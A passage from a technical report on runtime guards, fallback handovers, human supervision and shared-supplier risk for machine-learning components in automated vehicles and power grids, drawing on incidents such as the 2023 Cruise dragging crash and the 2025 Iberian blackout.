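total risk = cost of a missed danger × its rate + cost of a false intervention × its rate

They illustrate the second term with American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. While the pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor received correct readings of roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates impossible, so the monitor treated the readings as a sign that the aircraft's data network had failed. The resulting automatic reset blanked the main instrument displays during the recovery.

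A false intervention can also force people to take over in difficult conditions. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of railway signalling that shuts down needlessly. Staff then have to direct trains manually and may let two trains onto the same section of track.

On a grid, disconnecting a healthy line moves its power to the others. In the earlier three-line example, two needless trips would put the full permitted flow of 800 megawatts on one line that can carry 400. The extra current also brings the relays on the remaining lines closer to tripping.

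Designers who try to prevent false alarms can disable the guard when it is needed. Uber's one-second delay was one case, and a 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 was another. Two of the plane's four engines stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings.

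Making each false intervention less harmful is often a better solution. For example, Synergistic Simplex releases the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane instead of braking fully. After a false fuel warning on the A340, the pilots would have lost only the time they spent checking the tanks.

### What failure-free testing can show

If a system has dangerous failures at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e<sup>−λt</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need this probability to be no more than 5%. That requires

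t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Demonstrating a failure rate below one per million hours takes about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one vehicle driving day and night. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates that a fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need about 12.5 years. Two thousand cars could do it in under eight months, but only if the software and the driving conditions stayed much the same.

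The same rule applies to the guard, with demands in place of hours. The guard must handle about 3,000 demands without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing credible for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 demands without a miss. If the ten successful runs with an obstacle in the lane were a random sample of such situations, they would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%.

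At one demand per 1,000 hours, the guard would have to run for three million hours to face 3,000 real demands. Engineers can create demands much faster by feeding dangerous commands to the guard in a simulator, but the simulated demands need to have the same mix of causes as real ones. In the example with shared sensor faults, about 150 of the 3,000 demands should involve a sensor fault that also prevents the guard from detecting the danger. If the simulator supplies only correct sensor readings, the guard could pass all 3,000 and still allow 51 times as many hazardous events as engineers would expect from the test result.

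## What happens when the learned component is switched off or overruled

When a guard rejects a learned component's commands, or the component fails, something else has to run the car or the grid. The handover has five steps, and the guard's switching rule covers only the first two.

| Step | Automated vehicle | Transmission grid |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software finds a failed sensor or a dangerous command | Staff or software find that a tool is offline or its plan fails a check |
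| Decide | Drive on slowly, pull over or stop in the lane | Choose a conventional tool or a prepared plan |
| Transfer control | A fallback controller or a driver takes over | Operators take the task back |
| Reach a stable state | The car is stationary, if possible out of traffic | Flows, voltage and frequency are within limits |
| Recover | Someone checks the car before it drives again | Operators restore normal margins and any lost supply |

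A car can usually finish the first four steps in seconds, but a grid may need many minutes and has to keep supply and demand balanced throughout.

### The minimal risk condition

An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE describes as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk in this condition need not be minimal.

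Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just past a bend, and a lorry driver travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) first sees it from 80 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the lorry has 42.5 metres left to stop, which requires braking at more than 7 m/s². Few loaded lorries can brake that hard. Stopping on a level crossing or across the exit of a fire station can be just as dangerous.

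Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane, but it takes more working equipment. A car needs its brakes and enough steering to stay in its lane while it stops. To reach the kerb, it also has to know where it is and what is around it, and the problem that ended the trip may have made that information unreliable.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. She had entered a crosswalk against a red signal and stopped in the neighbouring lane, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and Koopman combined their findings into one timeline.

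| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its cameras and microphones |
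| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded driving mode, and the car slows |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The woman survived with severe injuries. According to Exponent's explanation, summarised in Carrier Management (2024), the software was wrong about where she was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was, so the car kept driving when it should have made an emergency stop. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The situation was beyond the system's capability, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers.

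A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The manoeuvre ended because of a much simpler signal, when her body held the car back, a front wheel spun, and the software registered that the car was not moving as commanded. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Remote staff could not have prevented the second movement, which began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped. A remote operator recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side", according to interview notes cited in the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

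A fallback needs its own accurate information about the situation. The Cruise car's software misjudged the collision, which triggered a pull-over manoeuvre that relied on the same misjudgement. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from remote staff, since its software had recently tracked a pedestrian nearby and then lost her.

Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, calling it an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that an automated vehicle has to respond reasonably to most of the bad situations other people create. A rule to stay put would also have required much less than perfect tracking, because the software would only have had to detect that a collision had occurred and that it had lost track of a person close to the car.

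Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but in their first meetings with regulators, Cruise's representatives relied on a video to show it and did not mention it. Connection problems disrupted the video in several meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then stopped its public robotaxi service, recalled its software and cut 24% of its workforce.

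### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Requiring a person's approval can cause a different problem when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic signals at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

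Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power cut. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. So many requests arrived together that answers were delayed, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

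An example with invented figures shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet of 500 cars normally sends two requests a minute, and ten remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer one, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If a power cut raises the rate to 30 a minute, 150 cars will be waiting after 15 minutes, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. The staff can handle ten times the normal rate, but they fall behind because the power cut makes many cars request help at once.

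A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was rolling out an update that gives the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. If the cars request fewer confirmations, the backlog should shrink, but more will depend on the software's decisions. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, although Waymo does not say how many of them a person had confirmed.

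After a collision with a person, a car should wait for help even if it blocks the road. But when hundreds of cars wait at traffic lights that are out, they create a hazard, so the operator needs either a fallback that works without remote staff or enough remote staff for the whole fleet.

### How a grid falls back

A control room that loses a learned advisory tool still has its relays, governors and automatic generation control, because the tool never replaced them. For the decisions it used to support, operators can fall back in stages:

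1. They return to conventional tools, such as the usual failure simulations.
2. They apply a prepared plan, for example the standard topology or one that staff have checked in advance.
3. They dispatch manually, instructing power stations to raise or lower their output.
4. If the frequency still falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers automatically. This is load shedding, the last resort.

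Operators may have to act to keep the grid secure when they stop using a learned tool's plan. Suppose the tool finds a topology in which a group of lines can carry 900 megawatts under the N-1 rule, while the standard topology allows only 800. If operators have to return to the standard topology while 900 megawatts are flowing, they must first shift 100 megawatts through redispatch. They therefore need to keep that redispatch capacity available whenever they use the tool's plan, and its cost reduces the plan's savings.

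Load shedding, the last item on the list, has become less dependable. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US electricity research institute EPRI, reports that in major incidents over the past five years, load-shedding schemes have increasingly disconnected less demand than expected. One reason is the growth of small generators on local networks. If a district uses 20 megawatts and its rooftop panels produce 15, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 5. If the panels produce 25, disconnecting the district removes a net 5 megawatts of supply and makes the shortage worse.

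The shortage can also be too large for load shedding to correct. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, describes an area that line failures cut off from the rest of the grid. Load shedding operated, but generation fell so far short of demand that the area collapsed immediately.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

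On 28 April 2025, load shedding operated as designed in Spain and Portugal but could not prevent a blackout that affected more than 50 million people. The grid's main problem was excessive voltage, which load shedding does not address.

Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less whenever they generated less.

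Late that morning, power was oscillating between parts of the European grid. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows how the disconnections then followed one another:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
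| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are disconnected |

When overvoltage protection disconnected a plant from the grid to prevent equipment damage, the plant stopped absorbing reactive power. The voltage then rose further, and protection disconnected the next plant. A relay that protects one installation can therefore spread a disturbance to others.

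Poor settings made the loop worse. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report, some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

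The diagram of causes in ENTSO-E's presentation and the official summary in its *28 April 2025 Blackout* give no role to AI or machine learning. The incident is relevant here because it involved the conventional layers that a grid would fall back on if a learned component failed. Three weeks after the blackout in Spain, excessive voltage disconnected every transformer between the 400- and 110-kilovolt grids in North Macedonia and caused a blackout there too (ENTSO-E, 2026).

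Load shedding may have added to the problem in Spain. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, which EPRI warns can raise the voltage and speed up a collapse on a grid with too little voltage control.

At 12:32, about 42% of the operators' shunt reactor capacity was disconnected and in reserve, partly because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. Operators had to reconnect the reactors manually, and there was no time to do so. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. It adds that the software operators use to assess such changes typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so several quick actions can leave them with an outdated picture of the grid. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review and have an interest in how people judge the grid operator, but ENTSO-E's panel also lists manual reactor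 switching among the causes.

Conventional controllers can also provide a faster fallback. EPRI describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which conventional controllers switched 35 reactive-power devices in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse. ENTSO-E's panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors.

### A time budget for the handover

Designers can check whether a fallback has enough time by adding up how long its steps take. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. In one example, a car travelling at 25 m/s has to hand control to its driver. In the other, a control room has to relieve an overloaded line after losing its learned tool.

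| Step | Car | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 0.5 seconds | 5 minutes, until the next scheduled simulation |
| Decide what to do | 0.5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Transfer control | 6 seconds for the driver to take over | 2 minutes to open and check a prepared plan |
| Reach a stable state | 8.3 seconds of braking at 3 m/s² | 12 minutes for power stations to change their output |
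| Total | 15.3 seconds | 22 minutes |

The car travels 175 metres before the driver brakes and another 104 while braking, for a total of 279 metres. If the road is blocked 200 metres ahead, the handover fails even if every step works as planned. To stop in time, the car has to start braking within 3.8 seconds, which leaves the driver only 2.8 seconds after the software makes its decision. A better design starts braking as soon as it alerts the driver, so the car stops after 129 metres.

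Suppose the line can carry the overload for 20 minutes before it gets too hot. The control room's handover takes 22 minutes, which is two minutes too long. Starting a simulation as soon as the tool fails could cut detection from five minutes to one, and the total to 18. A faster learned tool would not help, because changing the output of power stations takes most of the time.

The Iberian grid began to fall out of step 22 seconds after the disconnection near Granada, too soon for any version of this budget to have saved it. For events that fast, the fallback has to be automatic and already in place.

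### Practising the fallback

A fallback that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing. After the Iberian blackout, operators tried to restart several regions from local power stations, a procedure called a black start. Power Magazine reports that attempts failed in regions including Galicia and Andalusia, which then had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Some stations had difficulty starting, and voice communications failed at generators and local network companies. Operators did not fully restore Spain's transmission grid until about four the next morning.

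ENTSO-E's panel recommends realistic black-start tests and joint restoration training at least every three years. Three years is a long interval for equipment with faults that only a test reveals. If such a fault appears once in ten years on average, a fallback tested every three years will be out of order about 14% of the time, compared with about 0.4% if it is tested monthly. Black-start tests are too disruptive to run every month, but control room operators can switch off an advisory tool for one shift a month and work from prepared plans, which also helps them keep their manual skills.

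Sharma and Pursiainen recommend simulation-based exercises because stress and information overload impair people's judgement in a crisis. These exercises are useful only if they include the conditions that make a handover hard. A robotaxi company could simulate a power cut that stops half its fleet during the evening rush, and a collision after which the car's software reports that the road is clear.

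## What changes for control-room operators, drivers and remote staff

With a learned component, people act less and supervise more, even when every relay and brake unit stays in place. Grid operators who used to work out their own remedy for an overload now compare remedies that software proposes. Drivers watch the car steer, and a robotaxi company's remote staff answer requests from cars across the city.

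Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial processes, "Ironies of Automation", explains why supervising an automated process can be harder than running it by hand. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches for faults and takes over when one occurs. People are bad at watching a process in which little happens. To take over, they need practised skills and a current picture of the process, which they used to get from running it themselves. They also struggle to check a computer that a company bought because it decides faster or better than they do.

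Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. If a control room follows one software plan a day and one plan in 100 is bad, an operator who works one day in five will meet a bad plan about every 16 months. If the software improves tenfold, that becomes about every 14 years. The grid is safer on most days, but the operator has almost no experience of catching the software's mistakes.

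### How supervision fails

| Failure | In a control room | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | An operator applies a plan without noticing that it uses a line under repair | A driver looks away because the car has steered well for weeks |
| Unjustified rejection | An operator discards a sound plan because it looks unfamiliar | A driver turns off emergency braking after a few false alarms |
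| Loss of situation awareness | After a quiet shift, an operator no longer knows which lines are near their limits | A driver looks up and does not know that a lorry is alongside |
| Confusion about which layer is in control | Two operators each assume that the other has ordered the switching | A driver taps the brake, which turns off the steering assistance, and expects the car to follow the bend |
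| Loss of manual skill | Nobody on shift can find a remedy without the tool | A driver has to take over in heavy rain after months of little practice |

Over-reliance and unjustified rejection are opposite errors, so reducing one can increase the other. Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which ten are bad. An operator who accepts everything lets all ten through. A suspicious operator might catch nine of them but also reject 99 of the 990 good ones. Urging operators to trust the software more, or to trust it less, only reduces one error by increasing the other. Operators can reduce both only if they can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

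### Eight grid operators and one tool

TenneT's GridOptions, which proposes switching plans for the next day, has had the most direct test with professional grid operators. The test was part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied all eight senior operators who use the tool. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room while the researchers noted where the operator needed help.

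None of the eight operators failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two asked more often, which gave an average score of 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69. Three of the eight then worked freely on larger tasks and rated the tool 92 for usability and zero for workload. The researchers had picked two of the three because they did so well in the first round.

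The results show that experienced operators can use the tool without trusting it completely, but the test did not include a bad plan, so it could not show whether operators would catch one. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a more stressful situation might give different results. Several of them, including the lead author, work for TenneT, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

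In the recordings, the three operators followed nearly the same steps, but they sometimes skipped the last one, opening the substation drawing to see the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. This saves time for people who learned these substations before GridOptions existed. A recruit who learns the job with the tool may copy the habit without having the knowledge, and would then miss an error in the switching actions.

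Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, developed a test better suited to detecting over-reliance. They tested an early neural network that recommends actions to prepare the grid for equipment failures. Besides asking about trust, they measured how long the participant took, how much the participant changed on the simulated grid, and how far the grid was still outside its limits afterwards. They also recorded variation in the time between heartbeats, which shrinks as mental effort rises. With these measures, researchers can identify an operator who trusts advice that makes the grid worse. However, the trial had only one participant, and the study with eight operators used a tool that contains no machine learning.

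AI4REALNET has prepared larger tests. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's summary on the EU research website CORDIS, covers the year to September 2025. It describes 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from operators.

### Rail dispatchers with no time to take advice

DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's main rail network, has found that people may not use advice even when they don't distrust it. Its assistant, ADA-PMB, suggests changes to the order or track of trains when delays cause conflicts between them. Zieger and Richta (2025) explain in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* that the software solves an optimisation problem within 60 seconds. Machine learning only provides hints about train speeds, which give the solver a good starting point.

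To use a suggestion, a dispatcher reads it in a separate window, finds the trains in the main control system, judges whether the change makes sense, and telephones the signaller who will carry it out. Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers leave suggestions unused, especially when they are under stress with many conflicts at once, which is when the tool should help most. They give no figures. As an illustration, if each suggestion took three minutes to read, check and telephone through, a dispatcher could handle at most 20 an hour, and the software would have recalculated the situation three times before each call ended.

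According to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, the company has introduced the assistant in four regions, where it remains advisory. DB InfraGO plans to put the assistant's suggestions into its next central control system. The dispatcher will click on a warning symbol at the conflict's location and accept or reject the proposal, and the signaller will then do the same. They will need to talk only if they disagree. This will remove most of the effort while keeping two human checks, although quick approval could encourage over-reliance.

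Operators in TenneT's control room have a similar problem. When the forecast turns out wrong, they search through many separate systems, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observing them. In the GridOptions test, the operators rated the tool highly on every favourable quality in the usability questionnaire except how well it was integrated, which they rated three or four out of five.

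### Taking back control within seconds

A grid operator planning the next day has hours to consider a suggestion, but a driver may have only seconds to take over. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand a sudden request to take over an automated train from a remote desk. Their online experiment had 160 participants, 28 of them working train drivers.

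Each participant received eight requests, half while only monitoring the train and half while also doing a demanding visual search task. After each request, they watched a ten-second video of the remote desk and had to find the reason for the request in the first five seconds. The reason could be in the camera view, the train data or a list of messages. Half the participants heard only a warning tone, while the others received an alert that directed their attention to where the reason was shown.

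On average, they found 5.3 of the eight reasons. The side task multiplied the odds of finding a reason by 0.66, while the guided alert multiplied them by 2.18. A person who would otherwise find 60% of the reasons would find about 50% with the side task, or about 77% with the guided alert.

These results support part of Bainbridge's argument and complicate another part. With the side task, people answered more questions about the general scene correctly, perhaps because the task kept them alert, so monitoring alone was not the best way to stay informed. Yet this knowledge did not help them find the reason for the request. The train drivers were no better at finding it than people who had never driven a train. Manual experience may therefore help little on an unfamiliar screen, although a group of 28 is too small to rule out a modest advantage.

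The participants only had to report the reason, whereas a car driver also has to steer and brake. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car covers 125 metres in five seconds. Schackmann and colleagues cite a review of driving studies in which other activities delayed drivers' awareness and worsened their takeovers. The two to four seconds available to the operator in the Uber crash might be enough for someone already watching the road, but not for someone who first has to find out what is happening.

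### Remote assistance and remote driving

People can help a driverless vehicle from a distance in two ways. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a data connection. In remote assistance, the vehicle's software keeps control, and a person responds to its requests for information or a decision, such as whether a traffic signal is out of order. The person may confirm the software's interpretation, suggest a way round an obstacle or tell the car to stay where it is, and the software then carries out the manoeuvre.

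Remote driving depends more on the connection and the screen. Europe's Rail's *D38.7* (2026) describes a Swiss trial in which 24 train drivers from the national railway controlled a shunting locomotive from eight kilometres away. The trial found the arrangement workable for the people involved. Because remote drivers cannot feel the locomotive move, the report discusses adding signals they can feel, such as a shaking control lever, to make remote driving safer and more efficient. Acceptable delays are shorter on roads. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late, a car travelling at 10 m/s is three metres further on than the remote driver's screen shows.

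A remote driver can handle only one moving vehicle at a time, but an assistant can cover many because most of them need no help at any given moment. The number depends on how often cars ask and how long each answer takes. If the assistant is busy for a fraction ρ of the time and an average answer takes s minutes, the average wait is roughly

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

This assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer to answer than others. Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours and an answer takes one minute on average:

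| Cars per assistant | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 20 seconds |
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 11 minutes |

With 90 cars, the remote assistant still has a quarter of the shift free, but adding 20 more nearly quadruples the wait for help. A team that shares all the requests does better because its members are seldom all busy at once, unless an event such as the San Francisco power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help at the same time.

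The ratio of cars to staff is a poor measure of safety unless the cars can wait safely for help. One assistant may be enough for 90 cars if each car is parked at the kerb while it waits, but is not enough for two cars if either might need help within a second.

Remote assistance also depends on the software detecting that it needs help. In the Cruise crash, the software misjudged the collision and moved the car again before remote staff could intervene. Assistants who only answer the software's questions cannot correct a mistake it has not detected. To catch such mistakes, they would have to watch continuously, and each assistant could not then cover many cars.

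### Design answers and the evidence for them

#### Several options instead of one

GridOptions offers operators several plans to discourage them from accepting or dismissing a single recommendation without examining it. The TenneT test shows that operators can work this way, but it did not include a version with a single recommendation, so it is still unknown whether comparing plans reduces over-reliance.

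Comparing plans also takes time. After asking TenneT operators to think aloud while they worked, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, proposed a different arrangement for each timescale:

- For the next day, operators and software explore plans for several different weather forecasts, without committing to one.
- Later, during the day itself, they prepare a set of plans that operators can apply in stages as the forecast becomes clearer.
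- After an unexpected failure, the operator sets limits, such as one region and actions that take under five minutes, and the software quickly looks for a plan within them.

The last arrangement keeps the operator's judgement but moves it to the start of the decision. Nobody has yet tested this arrangement in an experiment.

#### Early warnings

An assistant can alert the operator in advance when its confidence is low, an approach that Leyli-abadi and colleagues include in their review of earlier designs. The warning has to arrive while there is still time for the operator's action to take effect before the deadline. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) calls the latest such moment the "last time to decide".

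In the earlier control-room time budget, the line can carry its overload for 20 minutes and power stations need 12 minutes to respond, so the operator must decide within eight minutes of the overload beginning. If the operator learns of the overload from the next scheduled simulation, five minutes in, three minutes remain to choose and check a plan. A warning before the overload begins would give the operator at least eight minutes.

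The train experiment suggests that a warning should also indicate its cause. But even a well-designed warning covers only the errors a model makes with low confidence. If a model makes half of its errors with high confidence, an operator who checks only the flagged suggestions will miss that half.

#### Adjustable autonomy

Operators can also decide how much the software does by itself. Mussi and colleagues describe two arrangements that railway companies are exploring. In the more automated one, the software reschedules trains by itself, and supervisors adjust settings such as train priority. In the other, dispatchers develop solutions together with the software.

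*Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispatching method whose settings people can change only within fixed limits, with software that logs every change. The method uses no machine learning. In five simulated disruptions, it got all the trains through, while a basic comparison method deadlocked every time. No dispatchers took part, so the test does not show whether people would choose good settings.

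With adjustable autonomy, each additional mode is another setting that a person can forget or misread. Operators are also likely to hand over more work when they are overloaded and least able to supervise it. One precaution is to show the current mode permanently on the main screen and require a deliberate action to increase the level of autonomy.

#### Practice without the tool

The case for practising manual work rests mainly on Bainbridge's reasoning. The experiments with GridOptions and the remote train desk were far too short to measure how skills fade over months or years. The train drivers' results suggest that people should practise with the screens and in the role they will have in an emergency.

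Working without the tool maintains manual skills but does not teach people to recognise bad advice. Trainers can teach this by inserting faulty plans into simulator exercises without saying which ones are faulty. An operator who would otherwise see a faulty plan once in 14 years could then see four a year. Trainers would also learn what share of faulty plans their staff catch, which the TenneT test could not measure.

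### Safeguard or scapegoat

People disagree about what a person in the loop contributes. Some consider human supervision an essential safeguard, perhaps the last one. A person may see that an unusual object is a child in a costume, or respond to another hazard that a runtime guard's designers never listed. European law also requires human oversight for some AI systems.

The opposing view is that a company may give a person responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. When something goes wrong, the person nearest to the machine takes the blame, and the designers have less reason to fix it. People who intervene can also introduce errors.

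The Uber crash supports both views. An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to brake. But Uber relied on one person to watch an uneventful drive for hours, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people do this badly.

According to Gaube and colleagues, a supervisor has to understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. For grids and vehicles, this leads to four practical conditions:

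- The supervisor has enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act before the last time to decide.
- Some of the information comes from outside the learned component. An operator who sees only the software's network model will share its mistakes.
- The supervisor can stop or change the action, and managers accept the cost of a cautious decision that later proves unnecessary.
- The workload leaves room for careful checking but keeps the person involved, and regular practice includes faulty advice.

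An operator reviewing tomorrow's switching plans can meet all four conditions. A driver who has been reading when the car signals for help probably fails the first, and a dispatcher handling dozens of conflicts and a telephone fails the last.

People can supervise a system over days or weeks even if nobody can supervise each action. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many decisions and then retrain or redesign the software. For example, engineers cannot approve each trip of a protective relay, but they can review a month of trips and change its settings.

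A company that counts on human supervision in its risk calculations should measure how often its supervisors miss a problem. The participants at the remote train desk missed about a third of the reasons for a takeover. If a supervisor missed the same share of dangerous commands, a third of them would get through, but even the lowest safety integrity level allows a safeguard to fail no more than one in ten times it is needed.

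## How risk grows when many companies and systems interact

A company can test its own software, guards and operators thoroughly and still help cause an accident, because its decisions combine with those of its neighbours and suppliers. Transmission grids had this problem long before machine learning.

### The European disturbance of November 2006

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German transmission operator E.ON Netz disconnected a double 380-kilovolt line. It had originally planned to do this after one o'clock the next morning, and had prepared for it with two neighbouring operators, RWE TSO and TenneT. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, E.ON Netz told its neighbours about the new time very late and did not properly check whether the grid would stay secure.

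With the line out of service, part of the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. More power flowed on a second line, connecting E.ON Netz's grid to RWE's. The relays at its two ends had different settings, and the flow was close to the limit at RWE's end. E.ON Netz coupled two busbars to reduce the current, without simulating the step first, and the current rose instead. The second line tripped, others followed, and the European grid split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

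UCTE concluded that neither a technical failure nor extraordinary weather had caused the disturbance. Divided responsibility also slowed the recovery, because some local network companies reconnected customers without consulting their transmission operator. Automatic protection and quick action in each area still prevented a Europe-wide blackout.

A modern topology tool could have simulated the busbar change in seconds, and UCTE recommended that operators test remedial actions by simulation. But the tool would also have needed the relay setting at RWE's end of the line, because even an error-free calculation using only one company's data could have shown a dangerous flow as safe.

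### Corrections that add up to an error

Software at several companies can create a feedback path that nobody designed. Suppose a grid is short of 100 megawatts, and each company's software corrects a fraction k of any shortage it measures. If n companies act at the same moment on the same measurement, a shortage e becomes

e<sub>next</sub> = (1 − nk) × e

The table shows the result for k = 0.5. A negative shortage is a surplus.

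| Companies responding | Shortage if all act at once (MW) | Shortage if they take turns and measure again (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | −50 | 12.5 |
| 4 | −100 | 6.3 |
| 5 | −150 | 3.1 |

One company acting alone halves the grid's shortage or surplus with each correction, so every company's program would pass a test on its own. With four companies, the grid swings between shortage and surplus indefinitely, and with five, each swing is 50% larger than the last.

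Automatic generation control gives each area its own error to correct, so that areas don't all correct the same one. Batteries and flexible loads that respond to a common price or frequency signal may have no such division. Identical software can also respond everywhere within the same second, whereas people's corrections are spread out because they react at different speeds. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the operational risks of AI. Designers can reduce this risk by assigning each device a share of the correction in advance, limiting how fast each device changes its output, or adding random delays.

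### Shared suppliers and models

Companies can also make the same mistake without reacting to one another. Suppose ten grid companies each use a demand forecast that leaves the company 300 megawatts short on one day in 100. If their errors are independent, two or more companies are short together on about one day in 230, and all ten are almost never short together. If they all buy the same model and it fails for all of them in the same weather, all ten are short on one day in 100, by a total of 3,000 megawatts.

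The average shortage is the same in both cases. But a company that relies on its neighbours' spare capacity will find they have none on the day it needs help. This is an industry-wide common-cause failure, and no company can detect it by testing only its own forecast.

Small utilities are especially likely to share a supplier because they cannot afford to build their own tools. Dairyland Power Cooperative in the United States, for example, offers its generative AI platform, VoltWrite, to other rural electric cooperatives. Products sold under different brand names may also contain the same underlying model. Stewart and colleagues warn that tool providers, integrators and model developers may not all understand the utility's safety needs.

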